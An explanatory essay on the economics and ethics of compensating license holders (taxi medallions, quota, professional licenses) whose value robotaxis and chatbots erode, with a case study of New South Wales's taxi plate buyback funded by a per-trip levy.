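# Compensating holders of licenses that AI makes worthless

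## What a license is worth and how AI can reduce it

A license is permission to do work that the law forbids to people without one. Cities license taxis, states license bars, lawyers and doctors, and national governments license fishing boats. Most of these rules are meant to protect people, for example by keeping cars safe or surgeons competent, but they also keep competitors out, which raises license holders' incomes. When a government drops the rule, or a new technology lets competitors avoid it, license holders lose that extra income. Some governments have then paid holders to give up their licenses, which is called a buyback, and some have raised the money through a transition levy, a small charge on each trip, sale or license. Other governments have paid nothing. The question of compensation has returned with artificial intelligence, because robotaxis (taxis driven by AI instead of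 a person) compete with licensed cabs, and chatbots answer questions that people used to take to a lawyer or a doctor.

A government issues a limited number of quota licenses, and holders can usually sell them, so they have a market price. The best-known example is the taxi medallion, the permit for a New York yellow cab. Vital City, a New York policy journal, puts the resale price of a medallion at over $1 million before Uber and Lyft arrived and below $200,000 afterwards. A qualification license is one that a person, such as a lawyer or a nurse, earns by training and examination and cannot sell. The number of these licenses is usually not fixed, but the length and cost of the training keep it down. These licenses cover a large part of the workforce. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that wants less licensing, the share of US workers who need a license to practice rose from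 5% in 1960 to 25% in 2020.

The value of either kind of license is separate from the value of the skill, vehicle or business that goes with it. Suppose an owner-driver clears $70,000 a year after car and fuel expenses, and could clear $50,000 for the same hours in a similar trade with no cap on numbers. The $20,000 difference is license rent, the extra yearly income a holder earns because the license keeps competitors out. Where owners lease their licenses to other drivers, the lease payment measures the rent directly. Nobody leases a law license, so economists estimate its rent by comparing incomes.

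AI can reduce all of these at once, but a payment for the license covers only the rent. According to Vital City, more than 80,000 New Yorkers drive for ride-hailing apps in a given month without owning a medallion. If robotaxis take their passengers, they would lose work, perhaps all of it, but no license value. Likewise, a lawyer's knowledge of contract law could lose its value because of a chatbot even in a country with no bar examination.

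### How yearly rent becomes a price

Someone who buys a quota license is buying the future rent. Call the yearly rent R, and call r the yearly return that the buyer could get on another investment. If the license lasts forever and the rent stays level, its price is

V = R / r

A license that earns a rent of $20,000 a year is worth $400,000 if the rate of return is 5%. A buyer will pay up to that amount because $400,000 invested elsewhere at 5% would also bring in $20,000 a year. Meilke and Cairns (2011) used this formula, annual rent divided by the rate of return, to value Canadian milk quota, which entitles a farmer to sell a set amount of milk in a controlled market.

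Few holders can count on forever. Let h be the chance, in any one year, that the state abolishes the license without paying. Suppose the rent arrives at the end of the year and abolition, if it comes, follows straight after. The license is then worth one year's rent plus a (1 − h) chance of still owning a license, all discounted by a year:

V = (R + (1 − h)V) / (1 + r), which simplifies to V = R / (r + h)

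If holders see a 10% chance of abolition each year, the price is $20,000 divided by 0.15, or $133,333. Barichello, writing on fishing quotas, uses a similar formula, R(1 − L)/(r + L − g), where L is the yearly chance that the profits fall to zero and g is the rate at which they grow. With no growth, his formula gives a price of $120,000. This is lower only because he assumes that abolition would come before the holder receives that year's rent.

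The price has dropped by two thirds although the law has not changed. An owner who paid $400,000 when abolition looked impossible loses $266,667 on the day buyers start to put the chance at 10% a year. The next buyer pays $133,333 and collects $20,000 a year, a return of 15%. Five percentage points of that are the ordinary return, and the other ten, or $13,333 a year, compensate the buyer for the risk of abolition. At a 10% chance each year, abolition comes after ten years on average, and ten years of the extra return add up to $133,333, the whole purchase price.

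So the discount may already have given a late buyer much of what a compensation payment would provide. This is true only on average, and a buyer whose license disappears after two years has collected just $26,667 of extra pay. It also requires that the buyer expected no compensation, since the prospect of a payment pushes the price back up.

The best evidence that real buyers ask for such a discount comes from California's dairy quota, a government-created right to a share of the higher-priced milk market. Sumner and Wilson (2005), in *Capitalization of farm policy benefits and the rate of return*, put the return to owning quota at about 27% a year, well above typical financial assets, and suggested that owners saw a serious risk of policy change. UC Davis's own account of the research, *Milk Quota Return at 23% Is No Bull, Study Finds*, gives an average of about 23% over 27 years, roughly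 8 percentage points more than the S&P 500 share index and 15 more than ten-year Treasury bills. Sumner and Wilson also found, in *Explaining variations in the price of dairy quota*, that the return rises when policy is uncertain, as the formula predicts.

The size of the gap is harder to explain by fear of abolition alone. If all 8 points were the yearly chance of abolition, the quota would have had about a one-in-ten chance of surviving those 27 years, as it did. At 15 points, the chance would have been about one in eighty. Farmers may have overestimated the danger, or some of the gap may have had another cause. The study of price variations did find that owners' access to cash also affected prices. The discount for policy risk is probably real, but a price alone doesn't show how large it is.

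### The transitional gains trap

The economist Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of how license holders come to depend on a privilege that no longer enriches them. In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), he asked why many government programs that look designed to help an industry do not seem to benefit the people in it. He argued that such a program produces gains for whoever is in the trade when it begins, but the price of entry then rises until it absorbs those gains. People now in the trade do no better than normal, yet ending the program would cost them a great deal. Tullock's main example was the taxi medallion, according to AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* (2023).

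Suppose, with the figures above, that a city caps its taxis and gives each working driver a free license. The rent is $20,000 a year and abolition looks impossible, so the license is worth $400,000. The first holder drives for a few years, sells, and retires with the money. The later buyer puts in $100,000 of savings and borrows $300,000 at 5%. Interest takes $15,000 of the yearly rent and leaves $5,000, a 5% return on the savings. Passengers still pay fares high enough to support the rent, but the driver is no better off than if the cap had never existed. If the city then abolishes the cap, the first holder keeps the $400,000, while the later buyer loses the savings and still owes $300,000.

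*Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?* (Moorhouse, 1984) quotes Tullock's description of such successors as "injured by cancellation of the original gift". This is a common reading of taxi regulation. The FTC, the US competition regulator, said that a popular account among economists is that the first generation of taxi medallion owners received windfall gains. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that later owners had paid for the restricted supply in the purchase price.

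Tullock's claim that later buyers earn only a normal return is about what they could reasonably expect on the day of purchase. Actual returns can be much higher. The Manhattan Institute also reports that New York medallions gained more than 2,700% between 1975 and 2013, against 1,675% for the Dow Jones share index, and few buyers in 1975 can have expected that. So two people with identical medallions, both bought at the market price, may have very different losses.

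Entry can also take time and effort, not just money. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, applied the idea to university degrees. The first graduates of South Carolina's state university learned Latin and Greek and were certified as upper class when few people in the state had such a certificate. More students followed until the marginal one did no better by studying than by going to work. The same reasoning applies to a qualification license. A young doctor has paid fees and given up years of income to enter the profession, and would lose that investment if the license stopped bringing in extra money, even though the doctor never bought the license from anyone. The comparison is imperfect because people who find the training easy may still gain more than they gave up.

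If passengers would gain more from abolition than holders would lose, buying the holders out could leave both groups better off. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, argues that the trap persists because a promise of compensation is hard to believe. Once holders have given up the privilege, they have nothing left to bargain with, and a later government can stop paying.

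The other obvious option is to make the change gradually. Adam Smith, whom AdamSmithWorks discusses alongside Tullock, wanted protections for established trades to end only "after a very long warning". But the warning itself lowers the price of a license. Kay (2004), in *nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, asked who would want to buy an asset certain to depreciate, and feared large losses for existing operators with little gain in supply. In the running example, an announcement that licenses will end in ten years cuts the price from $400,000 to about $154,000 that same day. The holder still keeps ten years of rent, which is much better than losing everything overnight, but a holder who needs to sell soon benefits little from the delay. Tullock mostly advised governments not to create such privileges, which is sound advice but doesn't help people who already hold them.

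### Three ways AI can remove the value

The most direct route is for a legislature to abolish the license. It may decide, for example, that a cap on taxis makes no sense once cars drive themselves, and cancel taxi licenses or stop requiring them. Then h in the formula becomes a certainty, and the rent stops on a known date.

A government can also leave the license in force and let AI services operate without one. California comes close to this. Its cities and counties license taxis, while robotaxis run on permits from a state body, the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already operates in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Commission data show that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year before (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides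 Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In August the commission had cleared Waymo to serve a much larger area, 18 counties in all, with San Diego and Sacramento among the additions. Local taxi permits are still valid after that decision, but they exclude fewer competitors.

In the remaining case, the license and its exclusive rights stay in force, but customers need the holder less. A tenant who gets a chatbot to explain a lease may never hire a lawyer, even though the lawyer still has the right to appear in court. Ride-hail drivers in Los Angeles, who also kept their right to drive, offer a rough parallel. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that drivers there have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing does not prove that Waymo caused the decline,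 and these drivers held no scarce license, so they lost work rather than license rent.

The market price doesn't show which of these is happening. If the $20,000 rent is sure to continue but shrinks by 10% a year as customers drift away, the license is worth $133,333, the same as with a level rent and a 10% yearly chance of abolition. Anyone claiming payment therefore has to show the cause of the loss as well as its size.

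The cause of the loss matters partly for legal reasons. A regulatory taking is a rule that removes so much of a property's use or value that the law treats it as expropriation. If the state abolishes the license, the holder can point to an obvious act of the state. If the state admits AI competitors, the argument is about whether the license promised a right to carry passengers, which the holder still has, or a right to be among the few who may. If customers leave of their own accord, the state may not have acted, and the holder looks much like a shopkeeper who has lost trade to a better shop, to whom few people think the state owes anything.

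The holder loses the same amount however the license loses its value, and governments have some choice about how that happens. If only formal abolition led to payment, a government could avoid compensating holders by keeping the licenses in force and letting robotaxis compete with them. The state's role is even less clear for professional advice. Where the law reserves legal advice to lawyers, a chatbot's answer about a particular lease may count as legal advice that the state has chosen to tolerate, or as the kind of information anyone can find in a book. The lawyer loses the client either way, but the state has given up part of what the license protected only if the answer counts as legal advice.

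A slow loss of customers is also harder to value than abolition, because it has no clear date before which an assessor can look up what licenses sold for. Even a quoted price can mislead, since regulators sometimes set it. Meilke and Cairns describe a ceiling on milk quota of $25,500 a unit in August 2009, with cuts to $25,000 by the following January. And a holder whose license is still in force owns something that may be worth a fifth of its old price or may recover, so the state would have to decide whether to pay for the fall in value or buy the license outright.

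## The arguments for and against paying

A legislature can choose to pay license holders even if no court would order it to. Suska (2016), in *Regulatory Takings and Ridesharing*, thought that owners of American taxi medallions had no plausible claim in court, but that legislatures might still do well to pay them.

### Reliance on a rule the state made

The simplest argument for paying is that license holders relied on the state's own rule. Michelman's *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967) traces this argument to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who saw property as a set of expectations founded on existing rules. On this view, people work and invest because they trust the rules to let them keep much of what they produce, and a government that upsets the rules without paying weakens everyone's trust. *Dealing with Losers* (2014), by the law professor Michael Trebilcock, adds that people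 who lose from a reform have usually made investments that depended on the old policy, and that sometimes the government meant them to.

The state's encouragement is clearest where it sold the license itself. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017) cites a New York City auction in February 2014 where winning bids for medallions ranged from about $805,000 to $965,000. If a city takes $965,000 for a place in a restricted market and later lets others in without a medallion, it has kept the money for something it no longer provides. But many holders bought their medallions from earlier holders, so the city did not receive that money.

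The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, the best-known critic of compensation, thinks the reliance argument is circular. Laws change often, and investors know it. Kaplow argues in *Transition Policy* (2003) that whether investors can reasonably expect compensation depends on whether governments normally pay it. So a government can't use those expectations to decide which practice to adopt.

Michelman partly agreed. He thought a state could declare certain investments unprotected, and gave liquor licenses as an example, since people compete for them even though the government can make them worthless. But the declaration has to be clear and narrow, and official practice has to match it. He also thought that someone who buys scenic land during a public debate about banning construction there, at a price that reflects the risk of a ban, has a weak claim to compensation if the ban follows. He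 compared such a claim to asking for a refund on a losing sweepstakes ticket.

By that standard, a city that enforced its taxi cap for decades and then auctioned medallions for close to a million dollars gave its buyers little warning. Someone who buys a medallion in late 2026 has had plenty of warning, because Waymo already operates in 15 cities.

### Demoralization, settlement and fairness

Michelman also proposed a rule for deciding when to pay. It compares three amounts:

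- Efficiency gains are what the winners would pay to get a reform, minus what the losers would demand for accepting it.
- Demoralization costs are the harm done by not paying. They include the distress of the losers and their sympathizers, and the production society loses because these people, and others who fear the same treatment, work and invest less.
- Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources it takes to agree on compensation, including with other people whose claims look much the same.

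A government that goes ahead with the reform has to bear either the demoralization costs or the settlement costs, so it should choose the smaller. If both exceed the efficiency gains, it should drop the reform.

Suppose ending a taxi cap would bring a net gain of $30 million, and handling the claims of 1,000 holders would cost $2 million. The city should pay if refusing would do $5 million of harm, but not if it would do only $1 million. The compensation itself, which might be $133 million, is not counted because it only moves money from some people to others. However, this calculation omits the effects of raising the money. Suska accepts that a levy on rides would reduce the number of rides, although he doesn't think that is necessarily bad.

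The harder problem is that nobody knows how large the demoralization costs are. Michelman saw that asking the claimants would not work, because they may not know and have reason to exaggerate. He relied instead on assumptions about ordinary people, mainly that they can live with the risk of accidents but remain anxious if a majority may deliberately exploit them. If he was right, payment matters more when a legislature abolishes a license than when customers gradually move to a chatbot, even if the holder loses the same amount.

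His other test, of fairness, drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who judged rules by whether people would accept them before knowing their own place in society. Under this test, refusing to pay is fair if the person refused should be able to see that a consistent practice of such refusals carries less long-run risk for people like them than a practice of paying would. Always paying would block some useful reforms because settling every claim costs too much, while never paying would ruin some people for everyone else's benefit. The test favors payment when claims are cheap to settle, when the reform's benefits are doubtful, and when one person bears an unusually large loss. A driver with all her savings in one medallion meets at least the first and last conditions.

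Kaplow replied that nobody can call a burden unfair without first saying what a fair share would be. Past gains make a fair share hard to define. Shapiro (2024), in *Takings and Givings*, points out that the US Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes, but not to recover what it gives. Cities that capped their taxis let the owners keep the rise in medallion prices, so if the public then covers the fall, the owners will have had the gains without the risk.

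### Legal change as a business risk

Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other uncertainty. His later paper uses floods as an example. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits in dry years while taxpayers cover the losses in wet ones. Kaplow thinks compensating people for changes in the law also encourages them to invest too much, and that investors who dislike the risk should insure against it or diversify.

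In the running example, the buyer who pays $133,333 already gets an extra $13,333 a year for bearing the risk of abolition, which is what fair insurance against that loss would cost.

But Suska notes that private insurance against adverse government action generally doesn't exist. Spreading the risk is also much easier for some owners than others. He reports that in Chicago, 2% of the owners controlled more than 40% of the medallions, while most had only one. A fleet owner could have put some money elsewhere, but a driver who had borrowed to buy a single medallion probably could not. Kaplow accepts that individuals may misjudge risks, and suggests that compulsory insurance can then be better than free government relief. For taxis, this could be a yearly charge on each license, paid into a fund before any abolition.

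Kaplow's case also assumes that the reforms are good. If a reform is a mistake, there is less reason to want people to plan their investments around it. In 2003 he wrote that "excessive exuberance or carelessness" on his part had sometimes led readers to see more advocacy in the 1986 article than he intended.

Some economists hope that requiring compensation would lead to better reforms. A 1980 article in *Regulation*, available from the Cato Institute, suggested that agencies would estimate costs and benefits more realistically if they had to compensate losers. Kaplow answered that the government doesn't collect the benefits of its actions either, so charging it only for the costs could make it too cautious. Suska thinks a charge on each ride solves this problem, because the people who gain from the new services would pay for the losses.

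If buyers already paid less for a license because they feared its abolition, the case for compensating them is weaker. Peter Van Doren, who studied New York medallions with Richard Sansing, makes this argument in the Cato Institute's *Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated*. The income from leasing out a medallion was worth $240,000 at 5% interest, but medallions sold for $100,000. He called medallions a "fairly priced lottery ticket" and concluded that fairness did not require compensation. In the formula V = R/(r + h), those figures imply a 7% yearly chance of abolition.

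Suska found a similar gap in Chicago. A medallion there earned $18,200 a year in July 2012. At the Treasury bond rate of 2.59%, that income would be worth about $702,000, but the average medallion price was $360,000. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because at Van Doren's 5% the same income is worth $364,000 and the gap almost disappears. Few people would accept a government bond's return on a taxi license, even if they were sure the law would never change.

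### How expected payment changes the price

If holders expect a payment of C when the state abolishes the license, the formula becomes

V = (R + hC) / (r + h)

With full payment of $400,000, the price of the license is (20,000 + 0.10 × 400,000) / 0.15, or $400,000, which is what it was worth when abolition looked impossible.

| Expected payment | Price of the license | Rent as a yearly return | Buyer's loss on abolition |
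|---|---|---|---|
| None | $133,333 | 15% | $133,333 |
| $200,000 | $266,667 | 7.5% | $66,667 |
| $400,000 | $400,000 | 5% | None |

The last row shows complete moral hazard. The buyer has no reason to care how likely abolition is, and would pay $400,000 even if the chance were 50% a year. A fixed half payment of $200,000 removes only half of the discount. If the state instead promises half of the market price, the license sells for $200,000 and the holder gets $100,000.

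In the classic analysis, *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) showed that if which land the government takes doesn't depend on how owners use it, paying nothing is efficient. Paying in full is inefficient because owners who expect it build too much on land that the state may take. If owners can influence the government's choice through their investments, neither rule is generally efficient. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputed the result with a model in which landowners authorize how much land the government acquires. In that model, investment is efficient whatever the compensation rule.

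Promising compensation affects quota licenses differently from land. A landowner who expects payment may put up a building that the state will soon demolish, which wastes labor and materials. But if a city has capped its taxis at 1,000, a higher license price doesn't add another taxi. The promise mainly transfers money to whoever holds a license on the day of the announcement, who gains $266,667.

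Compensation still causes some waste. Buyers may borrow more than they would if they could lose the money, and Kaplow warned that a promise of compensation gives interest groups more reason to lobby for privileges. In the example, the promise would raise the value of a free license under a new cap from $133,333 to $400,000, so a trade would have three times as much to gain from persuading a city to adopt the cap.

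Moral hazard can be much more wasteful with qualification licenses, because more people can train for them. If the state promised to replace any income that doctors or lawyers lose to AI, more students would spend years preparing for work that may soon need fewer people.

Suska's answer is to compensate owners without promising it in advance. They have already made their investments, so a surprise payment can't change those decisions. He admits that this stops working if governments do it too often, and fishing license buybacks test how quickly people come to expect another. A surprise payment can also be too generous, since someone who bought a license for $133,333 last year and receives $400,000 has tripled her money.

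### A privilege that customers paid for

The extra income that a restricted license brings its owner comes from customers. Suska writes that restricting entry to the taxi trade gave passengers higher prices, poorer service and longer waits. Drivers who didn't own a medallion often earned less than the minimum wage after paying to lease or finance one. If a levy on passengers funds the owners' compensation, passengers pay for the owners' privilege a second time.

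Suppose the city borrows $400,000 at 5% to buy out one license and covers the interest with a levy on rides. The interest is $20,000 a year, the same as the rent passengers were already paying. Passengers gain from more cabs and shorter waits, but the levy cancels out what they save on rent. If the city paid $133,333 instead, the interest would be $6,667 a year, and passengers would save the other $13,333 each year.

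The usual reply is the transitional gains trap, in which holders who bought their licenses never got the windfall. The objection is therefore strong against holders who got their licenses for nothing, but much weaker against those who paid full price. In theory, the winners from reform could buy these holders out. Offsetting Behaviour (2012), an economics blog, gives the usual explanation of why they don't, which is that such deals cost too much to arrange.

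Trebilcock's most extreme example is the British law of 1833 that abolished slavery in many colonies. It set aside £20 million, almost 40% of the government's budget, for plantation owners, and immediately freed only children under six. Many abolitionists accepted these terms because plantation owners had strong support in the House of Lords. Trebilcock concludes that major reforms are possible when political leaders reduce the cost to the losers and appeal to citizens' values as well as their interests. But the slave owners plainly did not deserve the money, which shows that a payment can be necessary to pass a law even if its recipients have no moral claim to it.

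### Exempting existing holders

Instead of paying existing holders, a government can sometimes let them continue under the old rule, which is called grandfathering. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, explained when this makes sense. Suppose a factory installed a legally required smoke scrubber five years ago, and a better and cheaper model is now available. A new factory should have to install the new model, but it may be best to exempt the old factory, which would have to buy and fit a second scrubber for only a small further cut in pollution. Shavell thought Kaplow and others had condemned grandfathering too broadly because they did not distinguish rules that set a required standard, as in this example, from strict liability, under which a firm pays for whatever harm it causes. A firm that pays for its own pollution needs no exemption, because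 it can decide for itself whether replacing the old scrubber is worthwhile.

Shavell counts training as a lasting investment too. Trebilcock notes that law, medicine and dentistry exempted existing practitioners when they raised their entry requirements. The same reasoning could apply if a state required new doctors to pass an exam in supervising AI systems.

Grandfathering helps much less when the reform lets competitors in. When a taxi cap ends, owners don't have to buy new equipment or retrain, but they lose rent. An exemption could protect that rent only by keeping competitors out, which would defeat the reform. Even where grandfathering makes sense, it may need a time limit. Shavell cites the US Clean Air Act, which exempted power plants built before 1970 from its stricter standards. Many of those plants were still running in 2008, and they produced most of the air pollution from power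 plants.

### Why license holders and not other workers?

Technology has always destroyed jobs and businesses, and governments do not usually compensate the people who lose them. The law professor John McGinnis used this point against taxi owners in Law & Liberty's *Against Compensation for Uber's Competitors*, arguing that they had no claim unless the city had expressly promised them exclusive rights. In a passage quoted in Law & Liberty's *Uber and Taxicab Licensing*, he compared them to blacksmiths, carriage makers and telegraph companies, and warned that compensation would make people slower to change jobs and governments more likely to suppress innovation.

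Suska replied that some cities passed rules that let ride-hailing companies compete, and so narrowed the rights that came with a medallion. That is different from standing by while technology improves, but it can't be enough by itself to justify compensation, because governments cause many losses that they don't pay for. Michelman gives the example of a highway renovation that redirects traffic and ruins the value of a business site.

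Suska also argued that taxi owners are unusually easy to pay. The city knows who they are, market prices help show what they lost, and a charge on each ride can raise the money. These are good reasons to think a scheme would work, but they don't show that taxi owners deserve money more than others. Ride-hailing companies have records of their drivers and what they earned, so a government could probably identify those drivers cheaply too.

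The better reason to treat some license holders differently is that the state sold them protection from competition, or restricted competition for so long that buyers reasonably paid for licenses, and then took part of that protection away. A translator who loses work to AI never had or paid for such protection. This argument justifies compensation only for the money people put into the license, not for their lost work. It is also weaker for lawyers and doctors, who invested mainly in training, as many unlicensed workers do.

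### Measuring the loss

Suppose the state abolishes identical licenses held by three drivers. The first got hers free, the second paid $400,000 and still owes $300,000, and the third paid $133,333 in cash after buyers had begun to expect abolition. The cost of compensating them depends heavily on how the state measures their losses.

| Measure | Free license | Bought for $400,000 | Bought for $133,333 | Total |
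|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $0 | $400,000 | $133,333 | $533,333 |
| Price before the threat | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Current price | $133,333 | $133,333 | $133,333 | $400,000 |
| Unpaid debt | $0 | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |

Refunding the purchase price fits the reliance argument best, because it returns what each person put in, but it gives long-time holders very little. The D.C. Office of the Chief Financial Officer collected medallion prices from several cities, and in one of them the price rose from $21,000 in 1961 to $766,000 in 2009. A refund of $21,000 would not cover inflation. This approach also needs reliable records of private sales.

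Basing compensation on the price before the threat protects people who could not have seen the change coming. Michelman discussed a brickyard that stood far from any neighbors until a city grew around it and banned brickmaking, which cut the land's value from $800,000 to $60,000. Even if the owner should have foreseen trouble at some point, Michelman thought the owner could still claim the difference between the land's value at that point and its value under the ban. The date is difficult to choose for taxis because New York medallions had already lost most of their value to Uber and Lyft before robotaxis became a serious threat. A payment based on the price before Uber would mostly cover losses that AI didn't cause. It would also overpay people who bought after the price fell, unless the state limited each payment to what the holder had paid.

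The current price is closest to fair market value, the usual US standard when the government takes property. Lee (2016) describes the common complaint that this standard ignores the extra value owners place on their property, and the common proposal to add a fixed percentage. That complaint seems stronger for a family home than for a license held to earn money. The bigger problem is that the current price already reflects the threat to the licenses. A government could announce abolition, wait for prices to fall, and then buy the licenses cheaply. Michelman raised a similar worry about an official who discourages construction along a planned highway so that the land will cost less.

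Paying off debt helps the people most likely to go bankrupt, but it favors those who borrowed over those who saved. If the third driver had borrowed the $133,333 instead of paying cash, she would have received help. Some of the benefit also goes to lenders, who might otherwise have to write off part of the loan. And if borrowers expect such help, they have a reason to borrow more.

A hardship payment would depend on the holder's income, savings and chances of finding other work. Money would go to those who need it most, and a wealthy fleet owner might get nothing. But need doesn't depend on holding a license. A ride-hail driver with a car loan and no savings could be in as much financial trouble as a medallion owner, and would have just as good a claim to help.

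## Australian taxi plates and the levy on every trip

New South Wales, the Australian state that includes Sydney, compensated its taxi license holders with money from a charge on every taxi and ride-hail trip. Most of its taxi licenses, called plates, were quota licenses that owners traded privately. A plate was worth A$367,000 in 2014 and had earlier sold for more than A$400,000, according to Startup Daily's *The NSW government is giving the taxi industry nearly $1 billion* (2022).

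Uber began operating illegally in Sydney in 2013, and the state legalized ride-hailing in late 2015. The New Daily's *Higher taxi plate levy proposed in New South Wales* gives the price of a Sydney plate as A$220,000 in December 2015 and about A$30,000 in 2022. The plates lost most of their value because the state let competitors work without them. They remained valid until the state abolished them in 2023.

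Prices outside Sydney also suggest that ride-hailing reduced the value of plates. A plate in the regional city of Tamworth still sold for A$150,000 in 2022, five times the Sydney price, while one in Picton, near Sydney, sold for A$5,000. A state minister said at the time that ride-hailing wasn't available in the regions the way it was in the city.

### Three offers in seven years

When the state legalized ride-hailing, it announced an A$250 million package that offered owners A$20,000 a plate. In 2018 it began collecting a levy of A$1 a trip, for five years at most, to pay for the package. The levy had raised more than A$259 million by June 2022, the Newcastle Herald reported. But by that September, according to The New Daily (2022), the government had paid out only A$145 million, about A$114 million less than the levy had raised.

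The government then made two larger offers within seven weeks.

| Offer | Total package | Per Sydney plate | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A$250 million | A$20,000 | A$1 from 2018, for up to five years |
| September 2022 | A$645 million | A$100,000, for up to six plates | A$1 until June 2029 |
| November 2022 | A$905 million | A$150,000, for up to six plates | A$1.20 until the end of 2030 |

Both of the later totals include the A$145 million already paid, so the new money in the last offer was A$760 million. Owners of regional plates were to get between A$40,000 and A$195,000 per plate, with no limit on the number of plates. These amounts come from the ministers' announcement on the website of Liberal Party NSW, the party then in government.

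NSW Parliament's *Point to Point Transport (Taxis and Hire Vehicles) Amendment Act 2022* (2022) raised the levy on each trip to A$1.20 from July 1, 2023 and requires it to end by January 1, 2031. The act also canceled the old licenses and left it to regulations to set who would be paid and how much. According to the government's note to the bill, NSW Parliament's *Point to Point Transport (Taxis and Hire Vehicles) Amendment Bill 2022* (2022), the state owes no compensation for the reform. Legally, the A$150,000 was therefore assistance that the government chose to give.

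The Act also tries to limit moral hazard. Anyone who transferred a license to gain a payment, or to change the amount they were entitled to, can lose the money or have to repay it. This rule could apply to a fleet owner who spread ten plates among relatives to get around the limit of six. But it is hard to prove why somebody made a transfer, since owners also sell plates or give them to their children for ordinary reasons.

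### Why the offer rose

The September offer disappointed plate owners, and by refusing it they gained another A$50,000 for each Sydney plate. Ministers called the November offer final. If the industry rejected it, they would not introduce the bill, and a review would work out a package based on the existing levy. Owners then had a strong reason to accept, because the A$150,000 on offer was five times the market price of a Sydney plate.

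Passengers had much less reason than plate owners to fight over the increase. An owner with six Sydney plates stood to gain A$300,000 from the change between September and November, while someone who took 50 rides a year would pay an extra A$10 a year, before tax. Uber objected to the longer levy in September and said it would lobby for an end date, but two months later the government raised the charge and extended it again.

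In *Taxi Reform*, the independent member of parliament Alex Greenwich says he and two colleagues also pushed for better compensation. He says that most owners were small operators, that many were migrants who had bought a plate to retire on, and that some still had loans to repay. He also says the government paid full value for hire car licenses when it canceled them. If so, the state treated two groups of license holders very differently, although both had bought their licenses under its rules.

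How the payment would be taxed could greatly change the value of the offer, but this was still unsettled when parliament passed the bill. The NSW Taxi Council (2022), an industry body, listed a ruling on capital gains tax among the steps still to come. Suppose an owner had paid A$367,000 for a plate and received A$150,000 for it. If the tax office treats the A$150,000 as the proceeds of a sale, she has a capital loss of A$217,000 and owes no tax on the payment, but if it treats the payment as income, she owes tax on all of it.

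The Australian Taxation Office usually counts industry assistance as income, because the holder doesn't have to give up the plate to get it. Its guidance, *Taxi licence holders*, excludes payments for surrendering a license from that rule. The New South Wales payments look more like payments for surrender, since the state was canceling the plates, even though the Act calls them assistance.

The tax treatment of compensation can remain unsettled for years. In 2023, a federal tribunal decided that payments from Victoria's Taxi Reform Fairness Fund were not ordinary income. Owners who had declared the money in their 2017–18 tax returns then had to lodge objections to have their assessments reviewed.

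### How the levy works

The taxi company or booking service is legally liable for the transition levy and owes the state A$1.20 for each trip. It can recover the money from the driver or the vehicle's operator, who can add it to the fare. Australia's 10% goods and services tax applies to the higher fare, so the levy adds A$1.32 to what the passenger pays, the amount shown in the NSW Taxi Council's *Fares and Charges* for June 2026. The extra 12 cents do not go toward the taxi package.

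Passengers probably bear most of the cost of the levy. Every taxi and ride-hail company owes the same amount per trip, so a company that raises its fares by A$1.32 doesn't lose customers to an exempt rival. It may still lose a few to buses and private cars, in which case drivers bear some of the cost through lost work.

The charge is also the same for every distance, so it adds 13% to a A$10 fare but only about 2% to a A$60 one. This matters for disabled passengers, whose representatives told IPART, the state's price regulator, that they typically make short trips and that drivers often refuse them (*Maximum fares for rank and hail taxi services from 1 July 2025*, 2025).

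Revenue is the number of trips multiplied by the charge. The trip counts below come from IPART and, for the last year, from the Point to Point Transport Commissioner, who regulates the industry.

| Year to June | Trips | Levy per trip | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48.5 million | A$1.00 | A$48.5 million |
| 2023 | 68 million | A$1.00 | A$68 million |
| 2024 | 82 million | A$1.20 | A$98.4 million |

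The state's receipts fit this calculation. IPART reports that the levy had raised A$327.7 million by June 2023, about A$69 million more than the Newcastle Herald's figure for a year earlier. Startup Daily's estimate of 175 million rides annually before the pandemic is hard to reconcile with these numbers. At A$1 a ride, that many would have raised A$250 million in under 18 months, but the levy took about four years to raise that amount.

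After June 2023 the levy still had to raise A$577 million of the A$905 million. At 82 million trips a year, that would take just under six years, until about May 2029. But the industry expected owners to get their money in early 2023, so the state would have to pay them before it had collected the full amount. If it borrowed the difference at 4%, the levy would need to run until early 2030. The legal end date therefore leaves some margin, and more if trips keep increasing. The Act lets the minister stop the levy early, though so far governments have only postponed its end date.

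For a few years, the levy may have roughly cancelled out what passengers saved when license rent disappeared, as in the previous section's example. At a 5% return, a plate price of A$367,000 implies a rent of A$18,350 a year. If each of the 5,643 standard taxis licensed in February 2022 had once earned that much, passengers would have been paying about A$104 million a year in rent, close to what the levy now raises. The comparison is rough because regional plates had different prices and some licenses were not permanent. Unlike the rent, the levy has an end date, and ride-hail passengers also pay it.

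An advantage of a levy on trips is that the state charges for the journey whether a person or an AI is driving, so a robotaxi company would presumably owe A$1.20 a trip as well. South Korean proposals to buy out taxi licenses before robotaxis arrive cite the Australian model.

### How much of the loss the state paid

The A$150,000 payment was 41% of the 2014 price. An owner who had also received the first A$20,000 got 46% in total. Neither percentage is adjusted for inflation or for the years owners waited. The A$150,000 was 68% of the Sydney price in December 2015, when ride-hailing was already operating.

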